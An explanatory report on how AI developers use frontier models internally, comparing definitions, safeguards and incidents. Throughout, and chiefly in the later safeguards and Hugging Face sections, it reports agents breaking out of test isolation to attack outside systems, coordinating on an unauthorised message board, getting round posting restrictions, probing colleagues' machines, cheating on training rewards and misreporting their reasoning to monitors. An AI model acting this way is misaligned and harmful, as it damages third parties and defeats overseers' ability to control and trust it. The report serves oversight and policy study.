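# Internal deployment of frontier AI systems: what counts, and how safeguards, access and use differ inside the developer

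## What internal deployment is and why companies keep models inside

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that developed it. Staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic typically use a new model for weeks or months before customers can, and some models never reach customers. While a model is only used internally, it may write the company's code, run its experiments and help build later models, often without anyone outside knowing it exists.

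An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. An AI system is a model together with its prompts, tools, data connections and other software, which strongly affect what it can do. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before each user request and shapes how the model behaves. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction.

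Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filters, monitoring, and isolation from other computers. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and testing. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals different from those its developer intended, can do damage without a malicious user, and therefore before it has any outside users.

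External deployment makes a system available to the public, customers or other parties outside the developer. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions, while employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, or connect the model to the company's own code and let it start training runs. The same weights can therefore carry quite different risks inside and outside the company. Kwon and Casper also distinguish internal deployment from development, because an internally deployed system is already working and producing value, but only for its maker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by the task the model performs, so a model on public sale can also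 count.

Outsiders see little of internal deployment, because it doesn't bring the user reports, independent research and press coverage that a public release does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for publishing more data, starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, employees who talk to journalists, or the few outside evaluators the companies have let in.

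### How the subject took shape

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. At the time, company safety policies and outside testers, including METR, concentrated on tests before public release. METR compared these with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense when the main danger falls on the consumer. Before an AI model is released, however, thieves may steal its weights, and testing the model's behaviour does little to stop them. Employees may misuse the model in secret, and a test after months of internal use comes too late to prevent that. An agent may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, and could do so during training.

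METR considered testing before release probably necessary, but it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier as well, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to secure the weights, monitor their own use, and disclose how they manage these risks, even for models they have not released. METR added that a developer can end the risks of internal use by no longer using the model, but someone could still steal the weights.

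Three months later, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a much longer paper, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It defines internal deployment, reviews more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts, and compares AI with industries such as pesticides and biological agents, where controls apply before a product reaches the market. It focuses on two dangers: people could lose control of a system that hides its aims, and a company or a few people within it could gain great power unobserved.

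The report is most useful for its account of how internal use differs from external release. Its web summary, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), lists three differences: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application. Lower safeguards means that a system inside the company may run with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than the public version. Privileged access concerns who can use or reconfigure the system, which may be the whole staff, a few executives or other AI systems. Privileged application means that the company can use the system for valuable tasks that no customer could give it, above all research on further AI.

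When Stix and colleagues wrote this, they called their discussion of safeguards speculative and knew of no public evidence about which company resources internal systems could reach. Between March and June 2026, METR published an assessment for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded, and repeats in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge. The words "plausibly" and "minimal" limit the finding, but it is still an outside judgement about systems in actual use, which nobody could have offered in early 2025.

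### How long models stay inside

The longest known delays are fairly old. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024, a delay of more than a year. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", about six months before ChatGPT came out. A company may use a long delay for safety work rather than simply hoarding the model. OpenAI used the early version of Voice Engine for safety research and to work out its safeguards, an approach that Stix and colleagues commend.

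Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, believe that the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4. Their evidence for this is thin. They cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5, but acknowledge in a note that this is only how long METR, an outside tester, had access. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer.

The dates are firmer for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of the model and its tests, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before opening it to wide internal use, the first time it had done so. It announced the model on 7 April, so the internal period lasted at least six weeks. After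 the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, and not to the general public.

By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had published measurements of models they had not released. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives pretraining loss figures that include one internal model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss on OpenAI's test data had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. They excluded the internal model, so the acceleration does not depend on it. If the faster pace continues, a six-week delay before release will put insiders'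 models further ahead of the public's than the same delay did in 2023.

Anthropic followed on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last three points on the curve were marked as internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, none of them released. On a combined measure of capability, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The August model had apparently been inside the company for at least three months when the curve was published. The curve shows that stronger models exist, but not how many employees use them or for what.

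Some of the unreleased models' work is public, though. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources who call these models "far more powerful" than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Unreleased models were also behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

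### The incentives to keep a model inside

AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work is very valuable to their employer. Stix and colleagues imagine a developer going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Revenue from selling access to the model could then look small compared with the gains from using it internally. Companies have said openly that they want to automate AI research. Kwon and Casper cite the goals of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Charnock and colleagues report Anthropic's self-reported figure for Mythos Preview, an average fourfold rise in staff productivity, though such a rise would not necessarily make AI research as a whole go four times faster.

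A company that uses its best model internally to save labour could also sell it, but competitors could then buy access and speed up their own research. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that materially accelerate AI research, which would widen the gap between internal and public models and make the internal ones more attractive to thieves. Stix and colleagues add that the market may tend towards a single winner, because training a model costs a great deal and answering one more query costs very little. In such a market, a leader has reason to hide how far ahead it is. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

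It is hard to tell how much companies already keep models inside for competitive reasons. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a company built around internal use. It has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier system inside. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, kept releasing frontier models through 2026, and when they have held a model back, they have cited safety. A company withholding a model to hamper its rivals would have little reason to announce that, so the public record probably understates this motive.

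The safety reasons differ from case to case. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could independently find and exploit zero-day flaws (weaknesses unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could have used that ability as easily as defenders. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the decision.

OpenAI was concerned about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), published by the Associated Press on 28 September, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports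 that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation.

Withholding a model protects much better against criminals using it to break into computers than against the model itself doing things nobody authorised. It removes most of the danger from criminals for as long as nobody steals the weights. But the company's own staff and computers would be the first exposed to a model that acted without authorisation.

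### The debate over internal-only models

Whether to release frontier models became an open dispute in November 2026. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, though outsiders might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and some insiders thought the problems could be fixed. The sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell from their number how common each view is among staff.

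Their worries were partly technical. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Models also write out less of their reasoning than they used to, and sources said that what the most advanced ones write is sometimes a false account of that reasoning, so human monitors have less to check. Several employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

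In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

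The reply is consistent with what METR argued in January 2025, and the employees' account supports it. Mills's sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Reserving such models for internal use would spare the public one set of risks, but the problem of controlling them inside the company would remain.

It would also have a drawback, which Kwon and Casper had identified before the dispute began. When a public model misbehaves, users and researchers notice, journalists write about it, and the company often makes improvements. A model used only inside the company gets none of that scrutiny, yet it may help design the systems the company eventually offers the public.

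## Deciding whether a use counts as internal deployment

A company that has to review, limit or report its internal deployments must first know which uses count. Most researchers and developers decide by who can access the system, while Charnock and colleagues decide by what the system does. The two approaches lead to different answers in the ordinary case where a company sells a model to the public and also uses it to build the next one.

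### The competing definitions

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". As long as outsiders cannot use the system, the definition covers it, whether it writes code or answers questions about holiday pay, and whether or not the company plans to release it later.

The definition draws on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, a scientific review from the British government. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes a sentence from that review that is looser than the definition. The sentence contrasts use by the developer with release to the public or to private customers, and doesn't require exclusivity. Pistillo calls internal deployment an umbrella term. It covers temporary or permanent exclusive access, work in any department, and anything from small self-contained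 projects to a system running large parts of the company's work by itself. Some researchers also call it "internal use" or "internal usage".

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment in nearly the same words as Stix and colleagues, but add that the system must be "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value". A tool that engineers are still building does not qualify, even if some of them can already open it. Under this definition, internal deployment starts when the company begins to benefit from the system, which may be well after the first employee gets access.

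*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has a looser condition on access. In Pistillo's quotation, it defines internal models as systems "only accessible to company employees", and perhaps to a few outside experts whom the company lets in. The definition covers models rather than acts of deployment, so a model that nobody is using still counts. This suits the report's concern with theft by foreign states and other capable actors, who can steal an unused model as easily as one in use.

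Developers have their own terms for kinds of deployment. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety policy, lists five. Internal deployment covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". In a limited deployment, a small set of vetted outside parties gets a final version, and in a controlled deployment, a small percentage of product users gets the model before everyone else. In a closed release, Meta puts the model widely into its products but does not publish the weights, and in an open release it does. Meta uses "development" for the training, fine-tuning and evaluation that happen before any of these deployments. It acknowledges that the industry and regulators have not agreed on what some of these terms mean.

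OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is less consistent in how it uses "deployed". In one place it refers to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Elsewhere it treats approving a model for "continued development and internal use" and deploying it as separate decisions, as though internal use were not deployment. Readers of such documents have to check what "deployed" means in each sentence.

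Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it internally for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use the model. They prefer the term "unreleased model" for one that outsiders cannot get, and they treat its risks as related but separate. For example, it is especially hard to assess how capable such a model is, and so how much damage a thief could do with it. They expect the two groups to overlap heavily, because a company will very likely give privileged work to a model that only it can use.

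### What the choice of definition changes

Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, the coding agent the company sells, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If customers could use the same version at the time, a definition limited to models available only inside the developer would exclude this work. But a mistake or sabotage in the work could carry over into the next model, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition.

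An exclusivity requirement also means that a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even if employees go on using it for the same work with the same permissions. A company could therefore escape any duty tied to the definition by putting the model on sale, without making its own use any safer.

The gap is narrower than it first looks, because Stix and colleagues and Kwon and Casper write about AI systems, and a system includes more than its model. A public model that can read the company's private code and start training runs is part of a system that no customer can use. Kwon and Casper seem to have such systems in mind, since one of their first examples is Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the public, set up with access to a company's own code and infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues restate the rival definition as one about models, and that reading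 excludes the public model. Meta's own definition is about models, so it is harder to defend in this way.

The test of privileged tasks also misses some uses. An unreleased model that only handles legal or personnel matters is internally deployed under every definition except Charnock and colleagues'. The same may be true of systems that work on the company's users. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that the AI model Grok will read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. Choosing posts for users is not on Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks, but Kwon and Casper regard such uses as high-stakes because the systems have privileged access and handle sensitive data.

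The better test depends on the risk. Meta expects catastrophes from cyberattacks, or from chemical and biological weapons, to come more often through models that outsiders can use. It thinks loss of control may be about equally likely under any type of deployment. If so, Charnock and colleagues' test is more useful to someone worried that a model will sabotage its developer, because whether customers also have the model matters little to that risk. Exclusivity matters more for theft, because a thief gains most from a model that nobody outside the developer can buy.

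### Four questions to ask about each use

A company can combine these definitions by asking whether the system is doing work, who can access it, which version and configuration it is, and what it interacts with. It should ask these questions about each use rather than each model, because it may test, sell and build on the same model in the same week.

A system is doing work if the company relies on its output for something besides learning about the system. Meta, like Kwon and Casper, treats training or building a system as development rather than internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, describe companies deploying models internally for weeks or months of "safety testing, evaluation, and iteration", so their usage includes testing.

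The stages overlap in practice, so a project's schedule is a poor guide to whether a use counts as internal deployment. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. During late-stage training, the company deployed several snapshots, or intermediate versions, for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more staff used them over time. The model was therefore being trained, tested and used at the same time. A company can still classify each use by where the output goes. If an engineer merges the model's code into the company's software, the model is being used for work even if it is unfinished, which is not the case when a tester scores its answers and discards them.

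Whether a use counts as internal also depends on who can reach the system. Employees are clearly insiders, but whether contractors are depends on the wording, since "personnel" normally includes them and "employees" may not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, suggests counting them as insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry include restricting the ability of both contractors and employees, including the chief executive, to get round a developer's rules on internal use.

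Requiring that a model be available exclusively to its developer is too strict, because it rules out models that outsiders have tested. Four companies let METR examine their internal models, but the companies were still deploying those models internally. Acharya and Delaney avoid this problem by allowing for a few outside experts, though "a few" is vague. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can use the system for their own purposes, as a customer or business partner can but a tester who may only look for faults cannot.

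The company then has to specify the exact version and configuration. A name like "Claude" or "GPT" is too broad, because customers may have a version that refuses dangerous requests while researchers inside the company have a helpful-only version of the same model. The helpful-only version is exclusive to the developer even though the model's name is public. A copy with extra training on company data is also exclusive, as is an ordinary copy with access to tools that no customer gets.

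Internal systems also keep changing. Public products have natural checkpoints because customers want stable versions. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system faces no such pressure, so its developer can keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other systems, which makes it hard to say where one system ends and another begins. Meta presumes that a model with minor changes has the same risk level as the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This saves work, but someone still has to decide which changes are minor. In its rules for reports on released models, Meta recognises that new tools or workflows can materially raise a model's capabilities without any new training. An internal record that lists only model versions would not show these changes.

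The last question is what the system works on, though Charnock and colleagues treat it as the deciding one. Under this question, some public models that the question about access would have excluded count as internally deployed. A public model that edits training code counts because it affects the next model, but one that drafts press releases does not.

Some developers accept that a system is internally deployed, then use its risks to decide whether a particular rule applies. Anthropic covers every public model in its periodic risk reports, but includes an internal model only if it could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those already covered. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to some internal models,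 and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Neither policy defines internal deployment, and a model outside their scope may still be in daily use across the company.

These answers suggest that a company should count any system that is doing work and that outsiders can't use in the same version and configuration. It should also count public models wherever they do privileged work. This rule is broader than any of the access-based definitions, but it excludes pure tests and employees' widespread use of public chatbots for routine office tasks.

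### Borderline cases under each definition

Most of the verdicts below are based on the wording of the definitions, because few of the sources discuss these cases directly. "Privileged only" means the use counts as internal deployment only if the system is doing privileged tasks.

| Use | Stix and colleagues | Kwon and Casper | Acharya and Delaney | Meta | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
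| Staff run a capability test on an unreleased model | Probably, as the testers have access | No, if they only score the output | Yes | No, this is development | No, the model is only the subject of the test |
| An unreleased model acts inside its own training run | Unclear, as nobody is using it yet | No, it is still being built | Yes | No, this is development | No, unless its output serves another privileged task |
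| Staff try out a new model in their daily work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Privileged only |
| Contractors use an unreleased model on the developer's behalf | Probably | Probably | Unclear, as they may not be employees | Probably, as "personnel" | Privileged only |
| Vetted outsiders test an unreleased model | No, on a strict reading | No, on a strict reading | Yes, if they are few | No | No for the test, but staff use may still count |
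| Selected organisations get a limited release | No | No | No, if they are more than a few experts | No, this is limited deployment | Privileged only, for the developer's own use |
| Staff work with a fine-tuned internal copy of a public model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Privileged only |
| Staff use a public model to write training code | Only if its configuration is exclusive | Only if its configuration is exclusive | Only if its configuration is exclusive | No | Yes |
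| The legal department uses an unreleased model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All five definitions clearly agree on only one case, in which staff do privileged work with a new model or a private copy of a public one. That is probably the most important kind of internal deployment, so the disagreement is less damaging than it looks in the table. A company that counted only this case would still include an unreleased model that writes its research code.

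In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, often with real software tools, and the training process adjusts its weights according to how well it scores. The model is acting, but the company's aim is to improve it rather than to get the tasks done. Other models may take part in the same run, for example by writing the tasks or grading the attempts. These models are already doing privileged work, in which Charnock and colleagues include generating training data and evaluating models. One run can thus involve both a model in development and another that the company has deployed internally.

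Staff trials of a new model, which companies call dogfooding, are both tests and work. Their purpose is to find faults by giving the model real jobs, and they count as deployment because the jobs are real. If an engineer uses the model to repair the training software, the repair and any flaw in it remain after the trial ends.

Meta's scheme has no clear category for vetted outside testers. Their access isn't internal deployment, because they aren't Meta personnel. It doesn't quite fit limited deployment either, because Meta reserves that term for a final version and testers often receive an earlier one. It fits best under development, which includes evaluation. That is reasonable for the testers' own access, provided Meta doesn't overlook employees who use the same early version for daily work.

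When a model has a limited release, the length of its internal deployment depends on the definition used. Delaney and colleagues count the internal period of Claude Mythos Preview only up to its announcement, which makes sense if internal deployment means exclusive access. By Charnock and colleagues' definition, internal deployment would have continued for as long as Anthropic's staff used the model for privileged tasks, even if outside partners also had access. A short internal period before release is therefore not evidence that a company makes little use of its models internally.

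### The cost of drawing the line too widely or too narrowly

If every run of a model counted as internal deployment, companies could hardly do research. A review before internal use depends on test results, such as those from Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview. If the tests were themselves internal deployment, the company would need the review before it could gather the evidence for it. Training also produces many intermediate versions, most of which never do anything useful. Approving each one separately would take reviewers' time away from the few that matter.

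Requiring reports for too many events can also make the reports worse. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report new privileged uses and material changes in risk, but concede that these may happen often enough to lead companies to file rushed or inaccurate reports. Requiring reports for capability tests and training runs as well would increase that risk.

A narrow definition creates a different problem, because companies can relabel operational use as research. Kwon and Casper warn that operational systems may escape regulation this way when the boundary of a research exemption is unclear. EU law, for instance, has exceptions for some research and testing. Automated AI research makes the problem worse, since "research" can mean research on a model or by one. Staff who study how an experimental agent behaves are doing research on it. Once the agent designs experiments for the next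 commercial model, the company is relying on its work, even if it calls the project "research".

Even a genuine test can have effects outside the company. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The test would not count as internal deployment under Meta's definition, and probably not under Kwon and Casper's. OpenAI still tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

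A company can contain a test without calling it "deployment", so the definition doesn't need to cover every test. Stretching it that far would bring back the problems of a broad definition. The highest risk level in Meta's policy, for example, applies when continued development could itself substantially contribute to a catastrophe, among other cases. At that level, Meta commits to continue development only if it can keep catastrophic risks within acceptable levels, whether or not anyone has deployed the model.

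## Checking which safeguards are weaker inside the company

Once a company decides that a use counts as internal deployment, it needs to find out which of the model's usual safeguards apply. Most safeguards are separate pieces of training or software, so a company can apply some and leave out others. Employees may therefore be using a model with all of its public safeguards, a few of them or none.

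Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer safeguards inside the company. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so the people who rely on it have a reason to want them off. There is also less commercial pressure to keep them on. A company that sells a dangerous or unreliable model can lose customers and its reputation, but outsiders rarely hear about the same fault in an internal tool.

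### The safeguards one by one

Employees may get a model before testing is complete because they get it before outside users do. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey of AI companies, *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside testers had finished only their tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) before broad internal deployment. Another said that the outside tests finished afterwards.

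Even completed tests can miss a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it spent an hour getting round its restrictions and published the results on a public website. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with more monitoring.

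A company can use a model internally at any stage of development, so the model may not yet have had refusal training. The company may also deliberately reduce refusals for research or testing.

Filters are usually separate models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Companies build them for members of the public they don't know. Inside the company, the same filters would interfere with legitimate work, such as a security team's study of attacks. OpenAI leaves its cybersecurity filters off when it measures how well a model can attack software, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

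Customers have to accept terms of service, whereas employees work under contracts and company policies. These internal rules can be stricter, since an employer can dismiss people as well as cut off their access, but outsiders can seldom read them. Neither set of rules constrains an agent that acts without anyone's instruction.

Monitoring isn't always weaker inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that by July 2026 the company was already monitoring most of its employees' use of coding agents. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they did not cover every internal test. In the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. At that time, an employee's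 coding session was probably supervised more closely than a test of a model's ability to attack computers.

Isolation means running a model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what the model can affect. Researchers depend on it more when they have switched off other safeguards. But useful work often needs a connection to something outside the sandbox, if only to download software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit nuclear systems, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that a sandbox with a download service isn't truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

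### Helpful-only models

Companies normally train public models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Helpful-only models are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and base models have not yet had the training that makes a model an assistant. Stix and colleagues describe experiments with both as normal practice in the industry. Companies keep both from the public because of the harm users could do with them.

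Researchers need helpful-only models to test what a model is able to do. If a tester asks an ordinary model for help with a weapon and it refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. That matters because outsiders sometimes find ways to get a model to answer anyway, and someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing. Researchers who build filters also need examples of harmful answers, which an ordinary model won't write. Kwon and Casper argue more broadly that unrestricted models are more valuable in research and development.

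None of this requires the company's everyday tools to run on a helpful-only model. If they do, as Stix and colleagues point out, every user of those tools gains abilities that the public version withholds, whether or not they need them for their work. A company can avoid this by reserving helpful-only models for the experiments that need them and giving everyone else the version with refusals.

### What a system can read, write and execute

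A system's affordances are the resources and permissions it has for acting, such as computing power, code repositories and internet access. They matter as much as refusals and filters, because tools let a model delete files or start a training run, when otherwise it could only give bad answers. Stix and colleagues divide permissions into reading, writing and executing, though they admit the division is imprecise.

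A system with read permission can take in information and draw on resources. For example, a system that reviews a company's code can see secret training methods and perhaps the code of the tools that monitor it. This example was hypothetical in 2025. The article *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that by 2026, OpenAI's internal coding agents could access code that governed their own safeguards, and that this was one of the company's reasons for monitoring them.

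Write permission lets a system produce new material for the company to use, such as part of the code that will train the next model. If an engineer has to approve the code before it runs, they have a chance to catch mistakes or sabotage. Execute permission removes that step, so a system can, for example, add its own code to the company's main repository without approval. Stix and colleagues called human review the best practice of the time, but warned that systems might soon write code faster than people could check it. Execution can also extend to the physical world, through robots or people who follow a system's instructions.

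Each permission a company adds makes the system more useful but harder to oversee, and the permissions are most dangerous in combination. A system with all three could find the code that restricts it, write a change and put it into effect. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that future internal systems would have several permissions at once, because a system that does AI research needs computing power for its experiments, software to analyse them and the internet to read new papers.

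Who can use a system and what the system can access are separate questions. A research agent with one authorised user may be able to change the company's entire code base, while an assistant open to all staff may have no tools. Having only one user does not limit the damage the agent could do by mistake, and employees could still misuse the assistant's answers even if it has no tools.

The two can be hard to separate when an agent works with its user's permissions. After OpenAI withdrew its long-running model, it replayed some of the model's earlier tasks under new safeguards. In one replay, the model searched other machines assigned to the employee it was working for, without good reason. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. The employee's permissions seem to have limited what the agent could reach, so an agent working for someone with wider permissions might have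 reached more.

### From speculation to evidence

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledges that training and evaluation "often do not include the production safeguards", meaning the ones it uses for customers. This confirms, for part of OpenAI's work, what Stix and colleagues could only suppose in 2025.

There is also evidence that internal agents have exceeded their limits at several companies. Booth recounts that Anthropic learned of one case when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from a Mythos model that should not have been able to send it. eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed tests in which models reached real organisations. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's attorney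 general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, counts at least 80 escapes from the company's test environments.

Not all of these incidents show that safeguards were weaker inside the company, since an agent may also get past a full set of safeguards. The Hugging Face incident is more informative because OpenAI has published which safeguards were missing and what it thinks they would have done.

### The Hugging Face incident

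In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. The isolation around the test failed, and agents reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, broke into its systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied private code and data. Nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

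In August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent review that showed the scale of the incident. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the review found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

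OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because it was testing its models' ability to attack software. Most definitions would class this as a test, not internal deployment, but it is the best public record of a developer running its own models without the safeguards it applies for customers. The table combines that disclosure with the estimates OpenAI published a month later.

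| Safeguard | During the test | OpenAI's later estimate of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse cyberattacks | Reduced | None given |
| Filters for dangerous cybersecurity work | Off | Would have flagged the high-risk answers as unsafe |
| Customers' system prompt and surrounding software | Replaced by a simpler, generic prompt | Attacks on systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate |
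| Automatic review, in which a second model checks risky actions | Off | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI rechecked |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Not running on these tests | The August version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Isolation | On, but failed | Not applicable |

The estimate for the filters is less impressive than it sounds, because leaving them on would have prevented the incident by preventing the test itself. Every task in ExploitGym asks for an attack on software, so a filter would probably have flagged the attacks OpenAI wanted as well as those it didn't. In OpenAI's products, these filters are supposed to stop such tasks from reaching the model at all.

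The system prompt and automatic review are more relevant, because they concern whether an agent stays within its task. OpenAI calls both results preliminary. Even if attacks had fallen a hundredfold, a few of the roughly 700 agents might still have attacked Hugging Face, and the message board would have let them share what they found.

The estimate for chain-of-thought monitoring is the most persuasive because it includes a time. But OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the behaviour they were supposed to catch. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but let the test continue. Another team had noticed the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed some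 of the gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

Most of what is known about these earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but leave out the weeks when staff could have prevented it.

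Some of the models' training still had an effect, even with their refusals reduced. A few agents that came across the message board would not join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not reliably distrust goals that came from other agents. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests from the public doesn't necessarily prepare it to question goals from other agents.

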